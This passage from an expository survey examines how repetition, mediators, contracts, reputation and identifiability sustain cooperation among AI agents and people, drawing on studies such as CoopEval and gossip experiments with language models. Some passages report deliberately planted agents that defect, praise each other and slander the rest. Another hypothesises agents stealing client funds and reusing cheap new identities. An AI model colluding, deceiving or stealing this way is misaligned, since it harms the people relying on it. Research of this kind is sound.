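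A player who defects first gets 3 points instead of 2 in that round, a gain of 1. In every later round the player gets 1 point instead of 2, a loss of 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, the players can expect four more rounds, so a player who defects gains 1 point now and can expect to lose 4 later. The threat of permanent defection is credible because each player's best reply to it is to defect too.

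The threshold depends on how much cooperation is worth. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. A defector still gains 1 point but now loses 2 in each later round, so a one-third chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation.

Repetition needs no outside authority, but it has limits. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, are played only once. They also call repetition brittle, citing a 2015 study by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour through a social network. As the researchers gradually changed the conditions, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from everyone to no one.

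Before a game that is played only once, players can sometimes disarm by taking turns giving up some of their options. Each step must be verifiable and small enough that neither player gains by stopping partway. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that this may suit AI agents better than people, since agents could commit code that prevents them from using certain strategies.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a fully public plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a useful mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choices are listed on the left.

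| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player who delegates earns as much as one who defects if the partner cooperates or defects, and 1 point more if the partner delegates. A player therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting, and two players who both delegate get 2 points each.

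The mediator must protect a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a player could exploit a delegating partner by defecting.

Navigation apps work similarly when they coordinate the routes of the drivers who follow them, while other drivers choose their own roads. A mediator must be able to act for the players, but it doesn't move points between them.

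### Contracts

Under a contract, players agree in advance to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose a player who defects must pay the other player *x* points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − *x* and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns *x*. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases if *x* is greater than 1. With a payment of 2, the game becomes:

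| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

At this payment, a cooperator gets 2 points and a defector gets 1 whatever the other player does, so neither player needs to trust or predict the other.

The contract takes effect only if both players sign. This requirement matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that payments each player promises unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

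Contracts should also work for the simple learners described earlier. If a player cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the player's expected score under this contract is 1 + (2 − *x*)*q* + (*x* − 1)*p* points. The contract changes the slope in *p* from −1 to *x* − 1. If *x* is above 1, an independent learner will therefore learn to cooperate without modelling its partner or caring about the partner's welfare.

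Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, extended contracts to Markov games, where payments can depend on what happens in a simulated world. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it before play begins. The researchers proved that if every agent can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, even after someone has deviated, which rules out empty threats.

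In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 1 point without a contract. The proposer can offer a contract under which both cooperate and earn 2 points each, but the partner then gives 1 of its points to the proposer. The partner ends up with 1 point, no worse off than without the contract, and the proposer gets 3. Since the proposer keeps whatever the contract adds, it does best by proposing the contract with the largest total payoff.

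The same reasoning implies that the proposer takes the entire gain, which is a drawback. The theorem also fails if several agents can make proposals, and the model doesn't allow for agents breaking their contracts.

The researchers tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learners, in games that included single-move dilemmas and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts lessened the dilemmas, but agents may turn down a good contract because they haven't yet learned how to play under it. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reduced this problem with a training method inspired by learning with several objectives. They also proved that a wider range of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents can't see the full state.

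### Testing the devices on language models

CoopEval (Tewolde et al., April 2026) is the first study to compare these devices on the same agents. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The models played in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and each was prompted to maximise its own points.

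The agents played four games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The third was a small traveller's dilemma in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2. In the fourth, the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business owner, whose business quadruples it. The owner decides whether to share the returns without seeing the investor's choice. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the owner shares. If the investor invests and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

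The earlier calculation gives a repetition threshold for each game:

| Game | Largest gain from one defection | Loss in each later round | Required chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Public goods game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Trust game (owner) | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |

The researchers told the models that the chance was 80%, so selfish players had good reason to cooperate in all four games.

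Besides repetition, mediators and contracts, the benchmark included two forms of reputation. In both, each model met randomly chosen partners from round to round. In the simpler form, it saw its partner's recent record. The fuller form added the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted for the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals took effect, but a contract also required every player to sign it.

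Tewolde and colleagues proved that every device can support cooperation in principle. In any game with an equilibrium and another outcome that all players prefer, players can obtain the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator, a contract, repetition or the fuller form of reputation. For devices that depend on future rounds, the result assumes that another round is likely enough. For the simpler form of reputation, they proved only that players can obtain these payoffs in an ordinary equilibrium. The proofs use strategies like permanent retaliation, in which players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

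In practice, the devices differed greatly in how much of the possible gain the models achieved. The table shows this share, where 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. The overall figures come from the study, and the figures for each game are calculated from its average payoffs.

| Device | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
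|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Simpler reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Fuller reputation | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages equal the share of choices that were cooperative. In the trust game, they measure only how often the investor invested, because investing raises the two players' total from 8 to 20 whether the business owner shares the money or takes it all.

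Contracts did best overall, mainly because of their results in the three-player public goods game. In that game, a player can't retaliate against one opponent without also harming the other, and a mediator can't cooperate unless all three players delegate to it. A contract rewards each player separately. In the two-player games, contracts had little or no advantage over mediators, and repetition did best in the trust game.

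The models usually designed workable rules. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Of the contracts they proposed, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma ensured that a player would never do worse by cooperating. One good proposal was often enough, since the other players could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which explains why mediators did worse than contracts in the mixed population.

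Models most often explained cooperative choices by citing their own payoff or the search for an equilibrium. This suggests that the devices worked as intended, by making cooperation the selfish choice.

A group can earn a high total but divide it unequally. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if all defect, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages are imprecise, but the researchers also note that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

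### Why reputation helped so little

Reputation should have been nearly as effective as repetition, since a player who defects can expect worse treatment from later partners. The fuller form of reputation, which includes the records of earlier partners, also makes it possible to distinguish unprovoked defection from justified punishment. The proof uses these records to label players good or bad. A player becomes bad by defecting when all its partners are good, but stays good if it defects on a bad player.

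The models instead cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. All but the two Gemini versions also defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many players had bad records from the start.

Reputation seemed to support less cooperation when the expected future was longer, although a longer future should make reputation more valuable. With the simpler form of reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. Cooperation under ordinary repetition barely changed. The models have trouble with indirect reciprocity, even though it comes easily to people, who tend to judge others by simple rules about their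 past conduct.

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

A mixed population of models may not stay mixed, because users can switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that score above average become more common. They began with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share by *e*^(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population), then rescaled the shares to sum to 100%. The payoffs came from the games already played, and the models didn't change.

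Suppose half of a population always cooperates and half always defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. Defectors always earn 1 point more, whatever the mix of the population, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 10% at each step until almost no cooperators are left.

Now suppose the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and players who use permanent retaliation replace the cooperators. If each round is weighted by the chance that it takes place, two retaliators average 2 points each per round. A retaliator facing a defector averages 0.8 and the defector 1.4, while two defectors average 1 each. In an evenly split population, retaliators average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so retaliators spread, and cooperation becomes more rewarding as they do.

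The language models followed the same pattern. Without a device, selection reduced the share of the possible gain from 7% to 2% by eliminating GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time. With repetition, the share rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators or contracts it rose to about 100%. GPT-4o was again among the losers, this time because it played the new games badly. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because a model's score there depends on the whole population rather than on separate pairings.

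A model's early success can also depend on partners that later disappear. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score at the start and the second-worst at the end.

But selection doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the example above, retaliators spread only if they make up more than a quarter of the population at the start. Below that, they meet too many defectors, and selection eliminates them. CoopEval's population already contained several models that cooperated well when a device was in place. A market that began with mostly uncooperative agents could move toward defection instead.

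### Choosing a good equilibrium, and enforcing it

Repetition, mediators and contracts make cooperation possible for selfish players, but most do not rule out defection. If one player always defects in a repeated game, the other does best to defect too. If one player refuses to sign a contract, the other's signature has no effect.

Conitzer and Oesterheld consider the choice among equilibria an important and neglected problem. Even players who both want to cooperate may disagree on the terms. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player might insist on defecting every fourth round while the other always cooperates. The first would then average 2.25 points per round and the second 1.5, and if they are patient enough, both can do better this way than by falling back to mutual defection. But if each insists on being the favoured player, they may end up with neither arrangement.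 Standard learning algorithms don't solve this, as the independent learners described earlier show.

Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem eliminates the inefficient equilibria, but only by giving one agent the right to propose a contract. In CoopEval, the vote helped models agree on a single proposal, and selection removed most of the remaining defection. Repetition has neither a proposer nor a vote, so agents must find a good equilibrium through play.

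Contracts and mediators also need enforcement. If a defector can refuse to pay, the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. A platform that holds the agents' money could deduct payments automatically, but it would have to detect who had defected. This is easy when there are two labelled actions, and much harder when defection means doing slightly less than one's share of the cleaning. A mediator must also follow its published plan, and players must trust that it will. Repetition avoids these requirements, so its 99% after selection is especially encouraging.

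Another difficulty with contracts is that the agent receiving a payment must value it. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to a new owner than to the person giving it up. Mediators and repetition don't require such transfers, so they remain options where payment is impossible.

The experimental evidence is also limited, because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times in each game. They acknowledge that results for individual pairings may not be statistically significant, and rely on totals from more than 50,000 decisions. These totals are adequate to show the large gap between having no device and having a contract, but the ranking of repetition and mediators is less certain, since repetition's share ranged from 33% to 89% across four games. The selection results have the same uncertainty because they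 use the same payoffs.

The games were also small, and the models had not been trained to exploit the rules. The researchers suggest testing the devices in sequential social dilemmas and against agents built to exploit them. Contracts may become harder to use as games grow more complicated. Even in the simple stag hunt, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had trouble cooperating under contracts, while every other device solved the problem.

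## Identifiability and reputation: whether agents cooperate more when they can tell who is who

Many remedies for social dilemmas rely on identifiability. A contract can fine a defector only if someone can tell who defected, and a player can retaliate only against a partner it recognises. People generally cooperate more when others can identify them, but whether AI agents do depends heavily on what their designers put into the reward or the prompt.

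*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a donor game in which one player can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. In the simplest theory of reputation, a player's image score rises with each gift and falls with each refusal, and donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. Identifiability is the probability *q* that a donor knows the recipient's score, and the donors' strategy resists free riders if *qb* > *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2, so *q* would have to be above one half.

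### How anonymity affects people

In *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2017) had 154 students at a Chinese university play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another. Of the students, 80 played anonymously and 74 knew who their opponents were. Students could give up 1 point to deduct 4 from an opponent's score.

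When students knew their opponents, cooperation replaced defection as the most common action, and the median payoff rose from −0.32 to 0.40 points per round. Higher earnings went with more cooperation among the identified students but with more defection among the anonymous ones. Students who punished more earned less in both groups, and removing the option to punish did not change the main result.

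Pairs played four rounds together on average, so both groups could practise direct reciprocity. Knowing the opponent's identity must therefore have had some other effect, perhaps making players care what fellow students would think afterwards.

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) compared games with and without direct reciprocity in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*. Participants in Brussels played 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with a new partner each round. They cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. For this difference to appear, participants needed to know only that their partner was the same as before, not the partner's name.

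Being observed has a much smaller effect on average. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson pooled 134 measured effects in *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018) and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and behaving generously, or about 2% of the variation in behaviour. But the effect can be large in some settings. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, cites a field study in which publishing participants' names led more people to join a scheme that benefited their community than a moderate payment did.

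### Reciprocity, partner choice and image

Identifiable people may cooperate because others can reciprocate, because others can choose whom to deal with, or because they care about their own image. Experiments often mix these effects, but each requires something different of an AI agent.

Reciprocity requires an agent's partners to remember and respond to what it did, but the agent itself only needs to value its future payoffs. Comparing fixed with changing partners mainly measures the effect of reciprocity.

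Partner choice makes players compete, because a merely acceptable player may lose out to a more generous one. Giardini and colleagues tested this in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021), where participants could gossip about one another between games. Cooperation increased when participants could be selected for a later game, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors.

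Other experiments disagree on whether partner choice has any effect beyond that of being observed. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that Barclay and Willer found people gave more when others could choose them as partners than when others could only watch. The paper's own study found no similar increase in people paying to punish someone else's misconduct. One possible reason is that being chosen guaranteed participants additional money in the earlier work but not in this study.

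Caring about their image can change how people behave even when nobody can respond. A reinforcement learner has no such concern unless a designer adds it to the reward. A language model might imitate it, since it learns from human writing, much of which deals with shame and reputation.

### People and agents in Clean Up

Researchers have tested how identifiability affects both people and trained agents in Clean Up, the simulated world in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. McKee, Hughes and colleagues first reported the experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). Hughes, Zhu and colleagues published a revised account in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025).

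They recruited 120 people and divided them into groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute games in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with the anonymous games. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, each player saw the other four in the same lavender colour and saw only their own bar. Players earned half a penny per point.

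The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. The table gives averages per game.

| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Group's score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

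Turn-taking is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Territoriality is 0 if all players clean the same places and 1 if their areas never overlap.

Identifiable people cleaned 18% more than anonymous people and scored 25% more. Identifiable agents cleaned 41% more than anonymous agents and scored 78% more. Only the direction of these differences can be compared between people and agents, because the agents' river and orchard had different growth rates and their games had half as many steps.

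Both people and agents took turns more when identifiable, and neither became more territorial. Hughes and colleagues think turn-taking is easier to discover than territorial behavior. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless another player goes to the river, so players can learn when to go. Five agents exploring at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate areas long enough to learn that doing so works.

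The increase in turn-taking among people was statistically clear but small. In the researchers' analysis, increased turn-taking accounts for about 29% of the human gain in score and 47% of the agents' gain. These estimates are based on correlations, so they don't prove that turn-taking caused the higher scores.

Anonymous human groups cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues overstate their result when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. The game may have made anonymous cooperation easier because, like chicken, it had greed without fear. Defecting raised a player's harvest from 372 apples to 466 when the other four cleaned, but lowered it from about 150 to 110 when the other four defected.

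### A reward for reputation

The agents maximised the following reward:

*r* = reward from the game − α × max(*m* − *c*, 0) − β × max(*c* − *m*, 0)

Here *c* is how much the agent has recently cleaned and *m* is the group's average. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares the agents' work rather than their earnings. The penalty for cleaning less than average, α, was between 2.4 and 3.0. The penalty for cleaning more, β, represents a dislike of being taken advantage of and was between 0.16 and 0.20.

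Suppose one agent in a group of five has a contribution level of 2, three have a level of 1, and the last has not cleaned at all, so the average is 1. The table shows their penalties with α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, and how the penalties change if the idle agent raises its level to 1.

| Agent | Penalty at first | Penalty after the idle agent cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest agent | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Each of the three others | 0 | 0.54 |
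| Idle agent | 2.70 | 0.54 |

By cleaning, the idle agent removes most of its own penalty. It also raises the average to 1.2, which puts the three others slightly below it and gives them a reason to clean more. The reward thus makes agents compete to appear generous. If nobody cleans, however, every agent is average and none has a penalty, so the competition starts only after some early cleaning, which untrained agents do by accident.

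This "reputation" is also short-lived. Each cleaning step adds 1 to an agent's level, which then shrinks by 3% per step, so the effect of a cleaning step halves in about 23 steps of a 1,000-step game. The penalties depend only on the agent's own level and the average, so they would be the same whichever of the other agents had done the cleaning.

### What the agents' behaviour explains

The agents reproduced the human difference between conditions, but they had been built to care about reputation. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the contribution levels that the agents used to calculate their penalties, so an agent could not tell whether it had fallen behind and had little reason to catch up. The match therefore shows that a concern for reputation is enough to produce the pattern, but not that agents learn this concern on their own.

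The experiment also doesn't establish why people cleaned more when they were identifiable. Hughes and colleagues say that other mechanisms could produce the same results. Partner choice can't be the reason, since the groups were fixed. Concern for image is plausible, because people's worry about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. Reciprocity may also have contributed, since players could fine one another or stop cleaning in response to a free rider.

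The identifiable condition also combined two changes, giving players distinct colours and showing how much each had cleaned. Showing the four others' contributions anonymously would separate the effect of knowing how much work others do from the effect of knowing who does it.

For AI agents, the most informative comparison would be between selfish learners that can see colours and contributions and selfish learners that cannot. Those that can see them might not cooperate more. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues described earlier, telling learners what kind of partner they faced eliminated cooperation.

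### Learners that spread and invent reputations

In the more recent *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), 15 learners played a prisoner's dilemma at randomly chosen tables of five, each playing the same action against everyone at its table. A learner's opinion of another rose when it saw the other cooperate, and fell when the other defected against it while it cooperated. Learners could share these opinions with others. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and defected consistently without it.

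The designer again made reputation part of the reward. An agent's reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1, was added to its points in every round, so going from the worst reputation to the best gained it 2 points per round, whereas it gave up 1 point by cooperating. Agents could therefore gain from a good reputation even if nobody treated them better because of it. This may also be why spreading opinions more widely made little difference, although Wu and Silva suggest the reason is that agents met most of the others anyway.

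The spread of opinions mattered more in Harvest, where agents can ruin the apple supply by picking too much. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for those without. The harvest was most sustainable when all agents shared opinions with each other, but it was also less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad name became a target for the whole group and had trouble recovering. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without this inequality.

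In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn both how to assign reputation scores to others and how to act on them. The scores have no fixed meaning, so one agent may treat a score of 0.7 as good while another does not. Agents with many connections in the network also learn different rules from those with few.

Agents are more likely to disagree about one another's reputations when each rates others on a private scale. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2018 result by Hilbe and colleagues on the "leading eight", a set of well-known rules for judging others that can sustain cooperation. Some of these rules become unstable when observers have private and noisy information, because their opinions of the same player diverge.

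### The donor game over generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop reputation-based cooperation without a hand-written scoring rule. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of the donor game. A donor could give any amount, and the recipient received double. No two agents met more than once, so only indirect reciprocity could make giving worthwhile. The researchers told agents to finish with as many units as possible but didn't tell them how long the game would last.

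Before deciding, a donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away the last time the recipient was a donor. It also saw what the recipient's partner in that earlier round had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

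Cooperation grew substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small initial differences may therefore have determined whether cooperation grew. GPT-4o's donations declined in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no lasting improvement on average.

When donors could see only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation grew less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not at all with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Longer records may have helped because they distinguish an agent that refuses everyone from one that refuses only agents that give little. They may also have helped by giving donors a better idea of how generous the group was. More information helped, but the researchers did not test agents without any record, so we can't tell how much cooperation depended on identifiability.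 All three models date from 2024.

### Gossip between language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without reputation. The agents played a donor game in which no pair met twice, and the prompt told each agent to maximise its own long-term reward. In one condition, only the two players involved learned what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

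The researchers proved that such gossip can sustain cooperation if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, γ must be at least one half, the same threshold as for repeated play with one partner. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish whether agents will cooperate.

The table shows how often each model cooperated when the game had no fixed end.

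| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

This is good evidence that language models can respond to being identifiable in the way self-interested players would. Six of the eight models never cooperated when their conduct stayed private, and all eight mostly cooperated when it became public. The averages for the bottom three models are imprecise because their results varied widely across the five runs. When the game had a known end, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some of the others kept cooperating.

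Reputation worked much better here than in CoopEval. One likely reason is that agents learn from a message whether the donor behaved badly, whereas with a bare record they must judge for themselves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than with full messages. CoopEval also mixed models with very different habits, which makes it harder for a group to settle on one standard.

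Gossip can be false. A 2007 experiment with people, cited in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, found that noisy third-party reports could still substitute for direct observation. Zhu and colleagues tested a harsher case by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared reports with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the defectors.

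### Fixed and shuffled partners

In October 2026, Gao and Raffo compared five small open models with the people in the Brussels experiment. Each model played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 in which the prompt said the partner would change. People cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one, but most of the models showed no such drop.

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
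|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Gemma's cooperation fell by 5 percentage points, the largest drop of any model. These models seem to cooperate habitually (or, in Phi's case, defect often) whether or not a partner can reciprocate.

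The comparison has weaknesses. Gao and Raffo simulated the changing partners with an agent that had no memory, and the model no longer saw a history with its opponent. Phi may have cooperated more only because the prompt contained no earlier defections to retaliate against. Gao and Raffo also appear to have run each condition only once per model. They tested far smaller models than Zhu and colleagues did, so their results don't contradict the finding that more capable models respond to reputation.

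### Agents that can be copied, reset or renamed

Every agent in these experiments kept one name and one record. Outside the laboratory, an operator can copy an agent, erase its memory, rename it, or run a different model under the same name. These changes matter because a reputation helps others predict what an agent will do and gives the agent or its operator something to lose.

A copy with the same model and instructions will probably behave much like the original, so the original's record still helps to predict what the copy will do. The incentive to cooperate is weaker, though, if the copies work for different owners. If a thousand copies share one record, an owner whose copy defects keeps the whole gain, while the loss of trust is spread over all thousand. Each owner is therefore tempted to overuse the shared reputation.

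When an operator replaces the model behind a name, the operator still has a reputation to protect, but the record may no longer predict how the agent will behave. In Affonso's survey, even models from the same developer sometimes differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Erasing an agent's memory leaves its public record intact, but the agent can use that record only if someone puts it back into the prompt.

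Renaming lets a defector escape its record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for people on the internet. Suppose everyone else in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who has never defected. A player who defects every round under a new name earns 3 points per round, minus the fee for the name. A player who cooperates earns 2, so defecting earns more whenever the fee is less than 1 point.

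Players can discourage others from defecting and then changing names by distrusting newcomers. If a newcomer has to cooperate for one round while its partner defects, it earns 0 instead of 2. A player who defects then gains 1 point in that round but loses 2 as a newcomer in the next, so defecting brings no expected gain if another round is at least 50% likely. But honest newcomers lose the same 2 points. Friedman and Resnick called this "paying one's dues" and concluded that some such penalty is unavoidable when players can freely replace their names. As an alternative, they proposed that a trusted authority issue each person a single, irreplaceable name.

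*Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies similar reasoning to markets of AI agents. An agent with a good reputation can keep it and earn from future business, or it can steal what clients have entrusted to it and pay to build a new identity. If a new identity is cheap enough, reputation alone may not prevent theft. The two lying agents that Zhu and colleagues introduced did little harm, but if identities are cheap, a single operator could create hundreds that praise one another.

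Chan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which is to give each running instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about that instance and others of the same kind. Aircraft registration similarly lets investigators look up both a particular aircraft and the history of its model. Linking the identifier to the model version would help others predict an agent's behaviour. Deterrence also requires a link to a person or company that cannot easily change its name, because an agent without lasting interests has nothing to lose. An identifier that shows the model's maker is also a group label, and partners may respond to that label rather than to the agent's own record.

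## Group identity: whether agents favour their own group, and why

People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even when the groups are meaningless. Language-model agents can do the same. Experiments from 2026 suggest that in most models a group label alone has a large effect only when agents give up nothing by favouring their group. When they have to give something up, what they have seen their group do matters more than the label.

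### Minimal groups in people

In a minimal group experiment, researchers randomly assign people to meaningless groups, such as Group A and Group B. Each person then divides rewards between two others, knowing only which group each recipient belongs to. Henri Tajfel and colleagues reported in 1971 that people gave more to members of their own group. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) reports that later experiments found the same when the groups were openly arbitrary and served no purpose.

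Cooperating in a social dilemma means giving up some of one's own payoff, whereas dividing rewards between two other people does not. The main evidence on cooperation is a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, which found that people cooperate more with their own group. It also found that this favouritism was often as strong between groups created for an experiment as between natural groups. *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context* (Imada, Ito and colleagues, 2024) attributes the favouritism to extra cooperation with insiders, not reduced cooperation with outsiders.

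### Attachment or expected reciprocity

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people favour their own group. Social identity theory, which Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, holds that people identify with their group, so they want it to compare well with other groups and come to value other members' gains much as they value their own. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed a rival theory, bounded generalised reciprocity, which holds that people help fellow members because they expect indirect reciprocity within the group. They expect members to help one another and to shun anyone with a bad reputation.

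Either motive can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma used here, so a player's choice to cooperate doesn't show which motive they have. Helping gives the other player twice as many points as the helper gives up. An attached player therefore cooperates if they value a fellow member's points more than half as much as their own, and a selfish player cooperates if they think this raises the chance of later help from the group by more than 50 percentage points.

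The theories make different predictions when the partner doesn't know that the two belong to the same group. A player who is attached to the group still has a reason to cooperate, but one who expects reciprocity doesn't, because the partner can't recognise them as a member. The meta-analysis supports reciprocity. People favoured their group when they could expect the partner to cooperate, for example because both knew they shared a group, or when their reputation was at stake. However, some experiments have found favouritism even under anonymity.

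Imada and colleagues tested the theories by giving participants two arbitrary memberships at once, one in Group A or B and another in Group X or Y. People cooperated most with partners who shared both memberships, less with those who shared one, and least with those who shared neither. This fits attachment better, because if a shared group merely marked someone as part of the circle, a second shared membership should add nothing. But the researchers also found some evidence that expected cooperation partly explained the effect, so both motives may be at work.

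### When outsiders all look alike

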